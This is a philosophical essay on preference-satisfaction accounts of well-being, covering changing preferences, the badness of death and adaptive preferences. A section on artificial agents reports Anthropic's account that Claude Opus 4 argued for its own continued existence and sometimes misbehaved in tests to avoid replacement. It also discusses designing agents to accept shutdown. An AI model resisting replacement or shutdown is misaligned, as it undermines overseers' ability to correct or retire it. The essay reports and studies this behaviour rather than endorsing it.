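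However, the grid has no row for Clara as she is now, before she has chosen. Bykvist says his theory doesn't deal with conflicts between preferences at different times or with the creation of new preferences. So we can't use it to decide how much weight to give Clara's present wishes relative to those she will have later.

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve shows why the missing row matters. He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes and values stay the same, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes and values themselves. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve measures Paul's extended preferences on a scale from 0, for the worst combination of situation and values, to 1, for the best. Paul now gives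 0.8 to staying a struggling artist and 0.3 to becoming a contented banker. After the change, he would give the banker's life 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, banking scores 1 and art scores 0.8. This assumes that the top of the banker's scale is worth as much as the top of the artist's, which someone could dispute. But Paul wants to remain someone who loves art, and this method gives that wish no weight of its own. Voorhoeve thinks such wishes are central to human life, because being committed to a friend, a partner or a cause involves wanting to keep caring about them.

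Judging by Paul's present preferences, those of an artist, has the opposite fault. Once he is a happy banker, we would have to say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, even though by then he would hate the idea. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't remove the difficulty. If he spent thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's, a time-weighted average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him even though he saw no value in them.

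Voorhoeve concludes that we should consider measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, including the conditions that help people develop the values they want to have. Doing so would mean giving up preference satisfaction as a complete account of a person's good. His argument doesn't apply to every change of taste. If a hedonist who likes fish comes to prefer steak, she keeps the same extended preference for whatever gives her most pleasure, and we can use it to judge which meal is better for her.

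### Changing what a person wants

If a good life consists in satisfied preferences, a person can apparently do just as well by coming to want what she has as by getting what she wants. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, considers this the main puzzle that changing preferences raise for preference-based theories. The diagonal rule seems to have the same implication, because it is based only on how well a person's attitudes would match the life she led, not on how the match came about.

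In a well-known example from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the drug will be pleasant or painful. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret having become one, but this wish will be weaker than your desire each morning.

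Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 each day. Adding up satisfied and frustrated desires gives a gain of 7 a day, or 2,555 a year. Parfit objects that the addiction doesn't seem to make your life better at all. The diagonal rule can avoid this result because it uses attitudes to whole lives, and you would probably favour your life as an addict a little less than you would have favoured the same life without the addiction.

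The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a case that is harder for the rule. He imagines that he is married to Sam, has close family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all his desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would make him more satisfied over his lifetime. St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, changes the case so that the pill gives him a desire to learn about the world, and he would leave everyone he loves to read about science. This makes it harder to object that the new life is simply less worthwhile.

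Suppose Arneson would feel 8 towards his life without the pill and 10 towards his life after it. The diagonal rule then implies that the pill would be better for him, even if he now feels −5 towards the life it would give him. Unlike the addict, he would have no regrets. John Rawls complained that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment for greater satisfaction.

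St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to take it. People can be wrong about their own good when they neglect preferences they will have anyway, as a young man might when he ruins his health. But if Arneson refuses the pill, the desires it would have produced will never exist, so he neglects nobody's wishes by refusing. He would be glad afterwards if he took it, but if a second pill then restored his old desires, he would probably think taking the first had been a mistake.

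One might accept that the pill would benefit Arneson but hold that nobody may give it to him without his consent. St. Jules replies that it would be odd if the purpose of this rule were to stop us from doing what is better for him. Arneson suggests that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. If he is right, it is hard to see what reason we would have to prevent the accident for the friend's sake.

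Dorsey's own example is less extreme. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would make her want just as strongly to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but denies that she has as much reason to take the pill as to take the tests. On his view, a person has a self-interested reason to pursue something only if it is good for her independently of the choice she is making. Being a pilot would be good for Faith only because she had taken the pill, so it gives her no reason to take the pill.

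Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change …?*, rejects this view and thinks three features of the example mislead us. We dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and going into space seems a greater achievement. In his own example, which has none of these features, a man called Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey and now prefers white. If he thought about it longer, he would come to prefer grey, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's view seems to imply that Riesen ought to choose white at once, but surely it doesn't matter which he does.

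In Heathwood's other case, Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay for life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather, and at present he doesn't care about either. It seems clear that he should take the first drug, because Fargo is cold. But he will prefer cold weather only if he takes that drug, so Dorsey's restriction seems to rule out the obvious reason for choosing it.

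*Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) explains this without changing preference-satisfaction theory. Faith probably has desires the story doesn't mention, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. Suppose this desire has a strength of 3 and her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, which gives 8. Taking the pill satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates the hidden one, which gives 2. Riesen has no comparable desire to go on preferring white, so it makes no difference which colour he chooses.

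This seems to be the best explanation of why the cases differ, but it only makes the pill less attractive. If the pill also gave Faith a desire of strength 6 to have lost her old ambition, it would score 5 − 3 + 6 = 8, the same as becoming an astronaut. Yu accepts this result. By the same reasoning, a pill that gave Faith even stronger new desires would be better for her than becoming an astronaut, and Arneson's pill is an example.

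The distinction matters for Ana too. Suppose a doctor could give her a drug in year three that would change her −4 for each remaining year to +4. If she longs to feel better, the drug would satisfy a desire she already has. If she is grieving and thinks cheerfulness would be a betrayal, the drug would frustrate her present desire. Simple addition favours the drug in both cases, provided her objection is weak enough.

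### Preference-affecting views

St. Jules proposes to protect existing attachments by denying that creating satisfied preferences is good in itself. On a preference-affecting view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we have no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. The idea is modelled on person-affecting views in population ethics, on which we should make people happy but have no reason to create people just because they would be happy.

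Different versions of the view count different preferences. A presentist counts only preferences that exist now. A necessitarian counts those that will exist whatever we choose. An actualist counts those that will exist given what we in fact choose. On the first two versions, Arneson's present love for Sam gives him a reason to refuse the pill, and the desires the pill would create give him no reason to take it.

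Each version has problems. Presentism ignores later preferences that are certain to arise, so it faces the same objection as the present-only rule. A necessitarian can count those preferences but has trouble with the case of Steven, whose liking for cold or warm weather depends entirely on which drug he takes.

Actualism gives an unstable answer in Arneson's case. If he refuses the pill, his actual preferences support refusing it, and if he takes it, most of his actual preferences support having taken it. Bykvist raised a similar problem for deferring to actual attitudes. An actualist could reply that both choices are acceptable, but then Arneson would lack the reason against taking the pill that actualism was supposed to give him.

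One way to deal with Steven's case is to say that creating a frustrated preference is bad, while creating a satisfied one is neutral. The drug that makes Steven want warm weather would then harm him, and the other would not. However, most new interests bring both satisfaction and disappointment. If only the disappointments count, taking up the piano or falling in love seems to be a mistake unless it serves some preference one already has. Yu's example of someone who has never tried Burmese food but would come to love it also counts against this view. She seems to have at least some reason to try it, even if she would now rather have Japanese food.

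Preference-affecting views are also neutral about creating happy people, so they give less weight to preventing human extinction, as St. Jules acknowledges. A compromise would count new preferences but let them outweigh existing ones only if their benefits passed some threshold. St. Jules rejects this because it still allows us to impose on people something they don't want. But the compromise can explain why Arneson should refuse a small gain and why Steven should choose the drug that suits Fargo, though any particular threshold would be hard to justify.

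### Artificial agents that can be made to want to continue or to stop

St. Jules thinks that something like Arneson's pill could become real if there are conscious artificial minds, because people could reprogram what those minds care about. Before an agent had any preferences, developers could also decide whether it would want to go on existing.

Suppose a company plans to shut down an agent after one year, and that the agent's preferences matter morally. The agent may rate its short life at −3 if the company makes it want to continue, but at +6 if the company makes it content to stop. The diagonal rule favours the second design, provided that both designs would produce the same agent. If they would produce two different agents, neither is better off than it would otherwise have been, because it would otherwise not have existed.

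Timing matters on preference-affecting views. Before the agent has any preferences, making it content to stop overrides no preference. Once it wants to continue, retraining it to be content to stop looks more like giving Arneson the pill against his will. Developers train AI models gradually, so there may be no clear point at which training starts to override a preference. Yu's hidden desires offer little protection, because developers might leave them out or train them away.

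The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object even to the first kind of design in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a probe with a humanlike mind, designed to be delighted to fly into the sun for science. They think such a being should have enough self-respect to value its own life and enough freedom to question the values it was given. A preference-satisfaction theorist can't easily agree, because the probe gets what it wants.

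Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has considered changing both its models' preferences and their circumstances. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), it reported that Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence in fictional tests where it faced replacement, and that it sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic wrote that part of the solution was to train models to view such situations more positively, and another part was to handle retirement in ways less likely to concern them.

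Anthropic therefore promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had become attached to particular models.

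Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. The next month, it announced that paying users could still talk to the model. It also announced that it had given the model a blog, after the model said in its interviews that it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Both steps go further than storing the weights. A stored model does not run, so storage alone would not satisfy a preference to keep running, but it would let someone satisfy that preference later.

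People disagree about whether such preferences matter morally. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic", and that either might be enough for their interests to count. In his August 2025 essay *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous, and argued that companies should not build systems that claim to suffer or to want a life of their own.

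The two sides disagree partly about whose preferences count. If preferences matter only in beings that can feel, a model's statements about retirement have no weight of their own unless the model is conscious. Some versions of preference-satisfaction theory imply that wanting something is enough, in which case a system that feels nothing could still have a stake in whether it continues.

Even then, we would need to know what the system wants, and its training makes this difficult to find out. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it hopes the model will have. Training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so Anthropic does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. For the same reason, a model that calmly accepts retirement or asks to continue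 may only be repeating what its developers taught it.

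## When one of the options is death

Clara, Arneson and Riesen will all survive whatever they choose, so each can later be glad or sorry. Death differs from a change of preference because it leaves no later self to approve of the choice or regret it. If Ana and Ben die now, Ana won't be there in year three to feel relieved, nor will Ben be there to wish he had waited.

This makes regret a test biased towards death. Advising people to choose whatever they are least likely to regret would always favour death, even for a contented person of twenty, because any life carries some risk of regret and nobody regrets having died. Approval is biased towards life, since Ben may come to approve of having lived but never of having died.

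The grid of possible lives can't settle the matter either, because Bykvist set aside how length affects a life's value, and Ana's two options differ by six years. The nearest case is in a later paper, *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022), which compares periods within one life by how the person feels about each period at the time. In Bykvist's example, an author finishes a great work and falls into a coma just before it is published. He has no attitudes during the coma, so the two periods are not comparable unless having no attitudes counts as neutral. Giving death a score of 0 likewise assumes that having no attitudes when dead counts as neutral.

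### Desires that give a reason to live

In "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that wanting something gives a person a reason to resist whatever would stop her from getting it, and death would stop her from getting most of what she wants. McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* examines a theory of the badness of death based on this idea. The theory depends on Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire, such as the desire to scratch an itch, gives no reason to go on living, and having the itch go away would be just as good as scratching it. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive to fulfil it. Ana's desire to see her daughter marry could be one.

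On the desire-based account, death is bad for a person only because it prevents the satisfaction of her categorical desires about her own life. Her death may not affect her other desires. For example, if Ana wants justice in a distant country but can do nothing to bring it about, her death doesn't make it any less likely. Death also deprives a person of satisfaction only if she could reasonably have expected to get it. If Ana would never have finished her book, her misfortune is mainly that she had no hope of finishing it, not that she died first.

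This is a problem for Hare's rule, which ignores now-for-then preferences. Most categorical desires are about later times, so they are now-for-then preferences. Under his rule, Ana's present desire to see the wedding doesn't count unless she still has it on the day, which she can't if she dies now. Anyone who thinks death is bad because it cuts off such desires must count at least some now-for-then preferences.

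### Goods a person does not yet want

McMahan thinks the desire-based account leaves out much of what makes death bad. A newborn may want someone to hold it, but it can't want anything to happen tomorrow. The account therefore implies that death is at most slightly bad for a newborn, and perhaps not bad at all if the newborn dies asleep. It also implies that a baby's death is usually no worse for the baby than a dog's death is for the dog, since the dog may have just as many categorical desires. McMahan finds these results absurd. He thinks death is bad for infants and animals mainly because it takes away the good things in their future, whether or not they can want those things in advance.

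Adults who die also lose goods they don't yet want, either because they have never thought of them or because they foresee them without caring about them. McMahan describes people who agree to have a child only to please a partner, and then find that parenthood matters more to them than anything they used to care about. No amount of reflection beforehand would have made them want to be parents.

The hardest case is a future good that a person would now regard as a corruption. McMahan imagines a teenager who would rather die young, though not right now, than become the middle-aged man he will become. McMahan admits that the point is controversial, but he believes that losing those later years can still be a misfortune for the teenager, because a longer life containing a clash of values can be better as a whole than a life too short to contain one. He adds that the longer life can also seem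 better to the person himself, especially towards the end. This is weak support, because the person makes that judgment only after he has lived on and his values have changed.

These objections work against theories that count only the desires a person has when she dies. They have less force against a theory that also counts then-for-then preferences, because a newborn who lives will have many of those. McMahan considers extending the desire-based account in this way, so that death is also bad because it prevents new categorical desires from forming and being satisfied. Without a restriction, the extended account would imply that never coming into existence is worse than dying, so he limits it to individuals who already exist.

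His remaining objection is that the extended account gets the explanation backwards. He thinks dying is bad because the person misses the goods, and that missing the desires for them is secondary. A preference-satisfaction theorist can answer that they are goods for the person only because she will want them. But the teenager is still a problem for this theorist, because he actually wants never to acquire his later desires, and it would be odd for a theory built entirely on preferences to give priority to the ones he doesn't yet have. Ben is in the same position if he thinks that being content to depend on other people would degrade him.

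### How closely a person is tied to her future

Most people think it is worse to die at fifteen than at one day old. If death were bad simply in proportion to the good things it takes away, the worst time to die would be just after one begins to exist. McMahan explains the common judgment by saying that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how closely she is psychologically related to herself at that time. In later work, he called such interests "time-relative interests".

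He adopts Parfit's psychological links, which include lasting desires, beliefs and character traits as well as memories and intentions. Two stages of a life with no direct links can still be joined by a chain of overlapping ones. Suppose a newborn would have 80 good years and a fifteen-year-old would have 65, with each year worth 1. If the newborn's relation to those years has an average weight of 0.1 and the fifteen-year-old's has a weight of 0.6, the newborn's interest in living on is 8 and the fifteen-year-old's is 39.

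McMahan supports this by imagining a creature that has one very pleasant experience after another but cannot remember or anticipate anything. The creature seems to have little interest in continuing to live, and if it died while a similar creature came into existence, hardly anything important would be lost.

Discounting later years in this way can reverse the totals for Ana and Ben, as Parfit's similar proposal did. Brink objected that weakly connected years are still equally parts of one life. But McMahan's claim is about how much a person loses by dying at a particular time, not how well her whole life goes. Ana could have a strong present interest in living on even if a shorter life would be better overall.

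McMahan also gives weight to whether the person wanted the good she loses. The loss is worst if she wanted it when she died and would still have wanted it when it came. It is less bad if she would have wanted it only later, and less bad still if she wanted it only when she died. Ben's year three is the second kind of loss and Ana's is the third, so Ben seems to lose more by missing that year, although he says he doesn't want it.

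Wasted effort also matters. The philosopher Michael Lockwood compared the plans of someone who dies early to bridges that stop in mid-air. If Ana trains as a surgeon for ten years and dies a month before she qualifies, her death takes away her future career and also much of the point of her training.

### Killing as thwarting a preference to live

Peter Singer, for many years the best-known preference utilitarian, based the wrongness of killing on the wish to go on living. As Pauer-Studer explains his argument in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, an action is wrong if it thwarts a being's preference, and the preference that matters in killing is the desire to live, so killing a being that has this desire is wrong. For a utilitarian, "wrong" here can only mean that the thwarted preference counts against the act, since other preferences may outweigh it.

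The argument explains why it would be wrong to kill someone painlessly in her sleep. As Tomasik points out, she never learns that anyone has killed her, but she wanted to go on living and she doesn't. Singer later came to believe that only conscious experiences matter, and on that view frustrating her wish can't be what makes the killing wrong, because she never feels the frustration.

In his earlier work, Singer held that a being unable to want to go on living has no personal interest in doing so. Killing it painlessly would reduce total happiness, but creating another equally happy being could make up for this. He denied that people are replaceable in the same way. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he says that thwarting a being's preferences about its future creates a debit that creating another being with an equally good life does not cancel. He accepts that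 other benefits could outweigh the debit. He also thinks it is wrong to kill an animal that anticipates its future to some extent, but less seriously wrong than killing a being that sees its future more clearly and further ahead.

McMahan replies that even a dog has an interest in living. Singer himself grants that any conscious being has an interest in experiencing as much pleasure as possible, and a dead dog can't experience any. Tomasik similarly suggests that if a mouse in pain has an implicit preference for the pain to stop, although it can't form the thought, it may also have an implicit preference not to die.

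In his second objection, McMahan compares two men whose wishes to live are equally strong. The first wants to see his children grow up and to finish a book. The second is very old and ill, has almost nothing to look forward to, and wants to live because he is terrified of not existing. If the badness of death depended only on the strength of the wish to live, death would be equally bad for both, but it seems much worse for the first. McMahan still thinks death would be somewhat bad for the second man simply because he wants to live.

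We can't tell from Ana's +10 which of these men she resembles. McMahan would give her wish more weight if she had it because of her daughter and her book than if she had it out of terror. A theorist who weighs wishes only by their strength has to treat the two wishes alike, unless the terror rests on a mistake that better information would correct.

### Whether death frustrates a desire or removes it

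The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because we no longer exist once we are dead. McMahan discusses a version of this argument about desires. Ana's desire to live ends when she dies, and a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated. If this is right, Singer's argument fails because killing Ana doesn't thwart her desire.

One reply is that people strongly want to keep their categorical desires. McMahan rejects it because death removes that desire too. His own reply starts with someone who loses a desire and lives on. Losing a conditional desire, like the desire to scratch, is as good for her as satisfying it, but losing a categorical desire she was happy to have is no substitute for getting what she wanted. McMahan then argues that if losing such a desire is bad for someone who survives, it should also be bad for someone who dies, since an unsatisfied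 desire can be bad for a person who is unaware of it.

The first step of this argument is doubtful. Parfit's former poet lost the central ambition of his youth, and it isn't obvious that he is worse off because it faded rather than being fulfilled. Someone who thinks he lost nothing of value when he stopped caring can also say that Ana loses nothing of value when her desires end with her death. But the poet went on to want other things, which may have made up for the old ambition, whereas nothing will replace Ana's desires.

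The Epicurean can also ask when death harms Ana, since she is alive before it and does not exist after it. Bykvist's example of the author in a coma suggests an answer. Publication satisfies the author's lifelong aim while he is in the coma, and Bykvist thinks this makes his life as a whole better without making him better off at any particular time. By the same reasoning, death could make Ana's life as a whole worse by frustrating her aims, even if there is no moment at which she suffers the harm.

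### Three ways to score the choice

So far, Ana's total has been −10 for living and 0 for dying. The table shows how these totals change under two other assumptions. Like Hare's rule, it leaves out now-for-then preferences.

| Assumption | Ana lives | Ana dies | Ben lives | Ben dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death scores 0 | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Death also satisfies or frustrates the present wish | −10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
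| Only frustrations count | −20 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

On the first assumption, living is worse for Ana. On the second, dying frustrates her present wish to live, which counts 10 against dying, so the two options tie. Her present wish affects the totals for both options, but her later wishes not to be alive affect only the total for living, because she will never have them if she dies now.

One might object that the second assumption counts the present wish twice. Bykvist points out that wanting not to have a headache usually means disliking headaches and being neutral about their absence. Similarly, Ana might love being alive and feel neutral about death, or dread death and feel neutral about being alive. If 10 is the whole difference between her attitudes to living and dying, we can count it for living or against dying, but not both. Either way, living is worse by 10. The options tie only if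 she favours living by 10 and also disfavours dying by 10.

On the third assumption, a satisfied preference adds nothing. If Ana lives, her satisfied present wish scores 0 and the five bad years score −20. If she dies, the only score is −10 for her frustrated wish. Living is therefore worse than dying. With only two bad years, living would score −8 and be better than dying.

This assumption comes from antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." The proposal for Steven's two drugs rested on the same idea.

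For Ana, the first and third assumptions give the same gap of 10 in favour of dying, because the later preferences that death would prevent would all be frustrated. For Ben, the two assumptions give different results. Under antifrustrationism, the present year counts against living, but the five years in which he would be glad to be alive add nothing in its favour, so dying is better by 10. This is a serious problem for the view. The same reasoning implies that it would be better for an infant to die painlessly than to have eighty happy years with one disappointment, provided that the infant has no present desire that death would frustrate.

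Defenders can reply that death can still be a harm on their view. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that, on such views, premature death can be a loss when it frustrates preferences, violates autonomy or ruins someone's life projects. This applies to Ana, but an infant doesn't have projects that death could ruin.

Singer considered a similar idea, a "moral ledger" in which creating an unsatisfied preference opens a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Since nobody gets everything she wants, every life would end in deficit. *Practical Ethics* considers setting a minimum level of satisfaction, short of complete, that would clear the debit, but calls this "a little ad hoc". It also suggests picturing lives as uncertain journeys, into which people at different stages have put different amounts of hope, time and effort.

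McMahan proposes a more promising compromise in response to Parfit's example of the drug addict. On his view, satisfying a categorical desire adds to a person's good, while satisfying a conditional desire only prevents the loss that frustrating it would cause. This explains why a person gains nothing by acquiring an itch in order to scratch it, or an addiction in order to feed it. It also lets Ben's later years count as good for him if they contain things he would want to live for, and not just small discomforts that someone relieves.

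Which of the three assumptions we choose may matter less than whether we count now-for-then preferences. If we include Ana's, which total +15, living scores +5 and dying 0 on the first assumption, +5 and −25 on the second, and −20 and −25 on the third, so living is better for her each time. Including Ben's makes dying better for him each time, since he now wants not to be alive in those years. These totals still leave out any retrospective wishes, and they do not determine whether anyone may act on them.

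### What a later wish to have died shows

Suppose that Ana lives, and says in year three, "I wish I had died." She may only want her misery that year to stop, which is a then-for-then preference. She may wish that she had died in year one, just after her daughter's wedding. Or she may wish that she had died at the start, even though she would have missed the wedding and the year she so much wanted to live through. Only the last wish conflicts with choosing to live now.

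On Bykvist's view, Ana's present year stays good for her, however much she later wishes she had not lived to see it. He applies his diagonal rule to periods within a life too, so a period is good for a person if she favours it while living through it. If she at first favours both halves of her life and later disfavours both just as strongly, the first half is still better for her than the second.

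The same applies to Ben. If later attitudes could change how good an earlier period was, five years of being glad about this year, at +2 per year, would cancel its −10, and he would not have had a bad year. That seems wrong, given what he is going through.

Bykvist thinks that attitudes to other times affect how good a life is as a whole. In his example, an artist had everything she could want in her youth, but depression kept her from valuing it. Later, she comes to appreciate what she achieved. Bykvist holds that her youth was still bad for her, but that her later appreciation makes her life better overall. A wish to have died would presumably make a life worse overall in the same way. Bykvist doesn't say by how much, but he suggests that it may depend on how long the attitude lasts, how it arose and how closely connected the person is to her earlier self.

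We have some reason to take such a wish seriously as a judgement on the whole life. McMahan accepts an example from Parfit in which a person can have either a life of normal length, full of strong desires that are satisfied, or an extremely long one that is barely worth living each day. With enough days, the second life has the higher total, but she would prefer the first, and her preference seems a better guide than the sum. Ana has two preferences of this kind, one now and one in year three, and they conflict. The later one is based on more experience of the bad years, but misery may also bias her view of everything that came before.

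It would help to know what she thinks on her better days. If she is glad on those days to have lived, her wish to have died probably reflects how bad the other days are. If she still has the wish when she feels well, and can explain why the wedding and the good year were not worth what followed, the wish is much more like a considered judgement that she should not have gone on.

Even then, her judgement is about a past choice. Suppose that after four terrible years Ana's illness lifts and she expects a good fifth year. She can consistently wish that she had died before the illness began and want very much to live now, because dying now would spare her none of the bad years and would deprive her of the good one.

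## Adaptive and degraded preferences

The rules so far depend on how strong a preference is, when a person has it and which time it concerns. How the person came to have it may matter too. Suppose Maya breaks her neck in a diving accident and can no longer move her arms or legs, or breathe without a ventilator. For three months she wants her doctors to switch it off, but two years later she is glad to be alive.

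Hare's rule would treat her like Ben and count her later years in favour of living. But we might doubt either of her preferences. She may be glad to be alive only because she has learned to expect very little. Her preference would then be adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to poor or restricted options. Or she may have wanted to die only because she was depressed or under pressure from her family. That preference would then be degraded, meaning that illness, lost capacity, coercion or manipulation produced it.

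### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the story in *Sour Grapes* to raise a problem for utilitarianism. If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his lack of interest hardly justifies keeping them from him.

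Elster contrasts the fox with someone who recognises that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, which he calls "character planning". Maya is planning her character if she accepts that she will never climb again and sets out to become absorbed in chess, but she may be more like the fox if she simply finds one day that climbing seems childish. Elster thinks character planning is good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the way unconscious adaptation is.

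The distinction between adaptation and deliberate planning is hard to draw precisely. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three versions of it in Elster's work and thinks none succeeds. On one version, adaptation is purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. On another, adaptation is unconscious, but people rarely form a wish for food or sleep consciously, and such wishes don't threaten their autonomy.

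On the remaining version of the distinction, drives shape our preferences in adaptation, whereas in character planning our preferences are shaped by our preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife wants to be the kind of person who obeys her husband, so she suppresses, without noticing, her wish not to wash the dishes. Her preference about what to prefer has shaped her other preferences, but she doesn't seem more autonomous as a result.

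Colburn proposes that adaptation is bad because it involves "covert influence", where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he admitted that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Hunger is different, because knowing what causes it doesn't make it go away. This suggests that we could check Maya's contentment by telling her that people often lower their hopes after an injury like hers, and seeing whether she is still glad to be alive.

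A person can choose a second-best option without having an adaptive preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that a fox who leaves to find other food, while admitting that the grapes are sweet, has not changed his ranking. A preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if the person ranks the same options differently because one of them is out of reach, and not because she has learned that it would require her to give up more than she thought.

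Maya may never have adapted in this sense. Just after the accident, she ranked life without paralysis first, death second and life with paralysis third. Now she ranks life with paralysis above death, but she might still take a cure if there were one. If she reversed the last two because she found out what her life would be like, she is better informed. But if she did so because she could not bear to keep wanting what she had lost, her new ranking is adaptive.

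### Adaptation as an objection to preference-based welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use adaptation to argue against measuring people's well-being by their satisfaction or preferences. Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which about 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. He took the difference as a sign that the widows had come to accept deprivation, not that they were healthier.

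Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no clean water, but did not seem angry about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that people often cite adaptation as a reason to reject accounts of well-being based on happiness.

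Preference-satisfaction theorists have some good replies. The widows misreported their health, or judged it by a low standard, but they may still have wanted to be well. The women in Andhra Pradesh wanted better conditions once they had learned more, so their informed preferences may have favoured clean water all along. And some people who seem to accept deprivation are only choosing the best of their bad options. Enoch discusses women in some conservative communities who go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. Such a woman may dislike this arrangement but think that defying it would leave her worse off.

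A woman who knows all the facts and sincerely prefers to go hungry is a difficult case for preference-based theories of well-being. Enoch presents their defenders with a dilemma. If preferences are like itches, their history doesn't matter, because an itch gives us a reason to scratch however it arose. If preferences are more like judgements about what is worth having, their history could matter, because some judgements are better grounded than others. But a theorist who accepts this is already relying on facts about what is worth having, and might as well base well-being on those facts directly.

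Counting only preferences that the person formed herself or would endorse may not avoid this choice, because the woman's preferences may also pass those tests. A theorist might try them because they don't require us to rank what she wants.

### Four tests for discounting a preference

Elster's test discounts a preference if it formed because the person unconsciously gave up wanting what she couldn't have. Enoch agrees that this is usually irrational in some way. The pain of having a wish is no evidence about whether its object is worth wanting, just as an offer of money to believe that the number of stars is even is no evidence that it is. But adapting can still be sensible, and for someone living under oppression it may be essential for survival.

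Nussbaum judges a preference by its content, comparing it with a list of central capabilities that includes life, bodily health and control over one's surroundings. The philosopher Serene Khader uses a more cautious test. She discounts a preference if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably change it in better conditions after thinking it over. She wants development workers to discuss such preferences with the people who have them, and doesn't assume that these people lack autonomy.

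Enoch objects that the content of a preference can't settle whether it is autonomous. If someone unjustly manipulates a person into wanting something good, her new preference is not her own. And a woman might autonomously choose to go hungry for her husband out of love, in a society that puts no pressure on women to do so. These are good objections to a test of autonomy, but they matter less to Khader, who asks whether a preference is a reliable guide to the person's good.

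The philosopher Donald Bruckner, who thinks many adaptive preferences are fully rational, asks whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. But adaptation can affect that reflection too. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on at every level. He may endorse his preference completely only because the community has shaped him so thoroughly.

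Enoch therefore asks whether an injustice against the person shaped the preference. The fox's preference passes this test because nobody wronged him, but it would fail if the grapes had been his and someone had stolen them. The injustice must also cause the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and she comes to love playing it, that love can still be her own. Enoch thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. He also allows that a person can make such a preference her own by knowingly endorsing it later.

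Pettigrew doubts that injustice always has this effect. In his example, a gay man who has always valued self-reliance joins an activist group because he can't overcome homophobia alone. He comes to prefer working with others, and would do so even if he could succeed without them. Oppression shaped this preference, but it seems to be his own. Enoch could answer that the man has made it his own, but this brings back some of the reliance on endorsement that Enoch wanted to avoid.

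Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. In an imagined society, women have caring roles and come to want them, while men have self-interested roles and want those. Neither sex has extreme preferences, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether its members' preferences are suspect, but on Enoch's account, whether those preferences are suspect depends on whether the society is unjust. The problem seems less serious when we can recognise an injustice without considering anyone's preferences, as when a hospital neglects a patient.

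The table applies the four tests to Maya.

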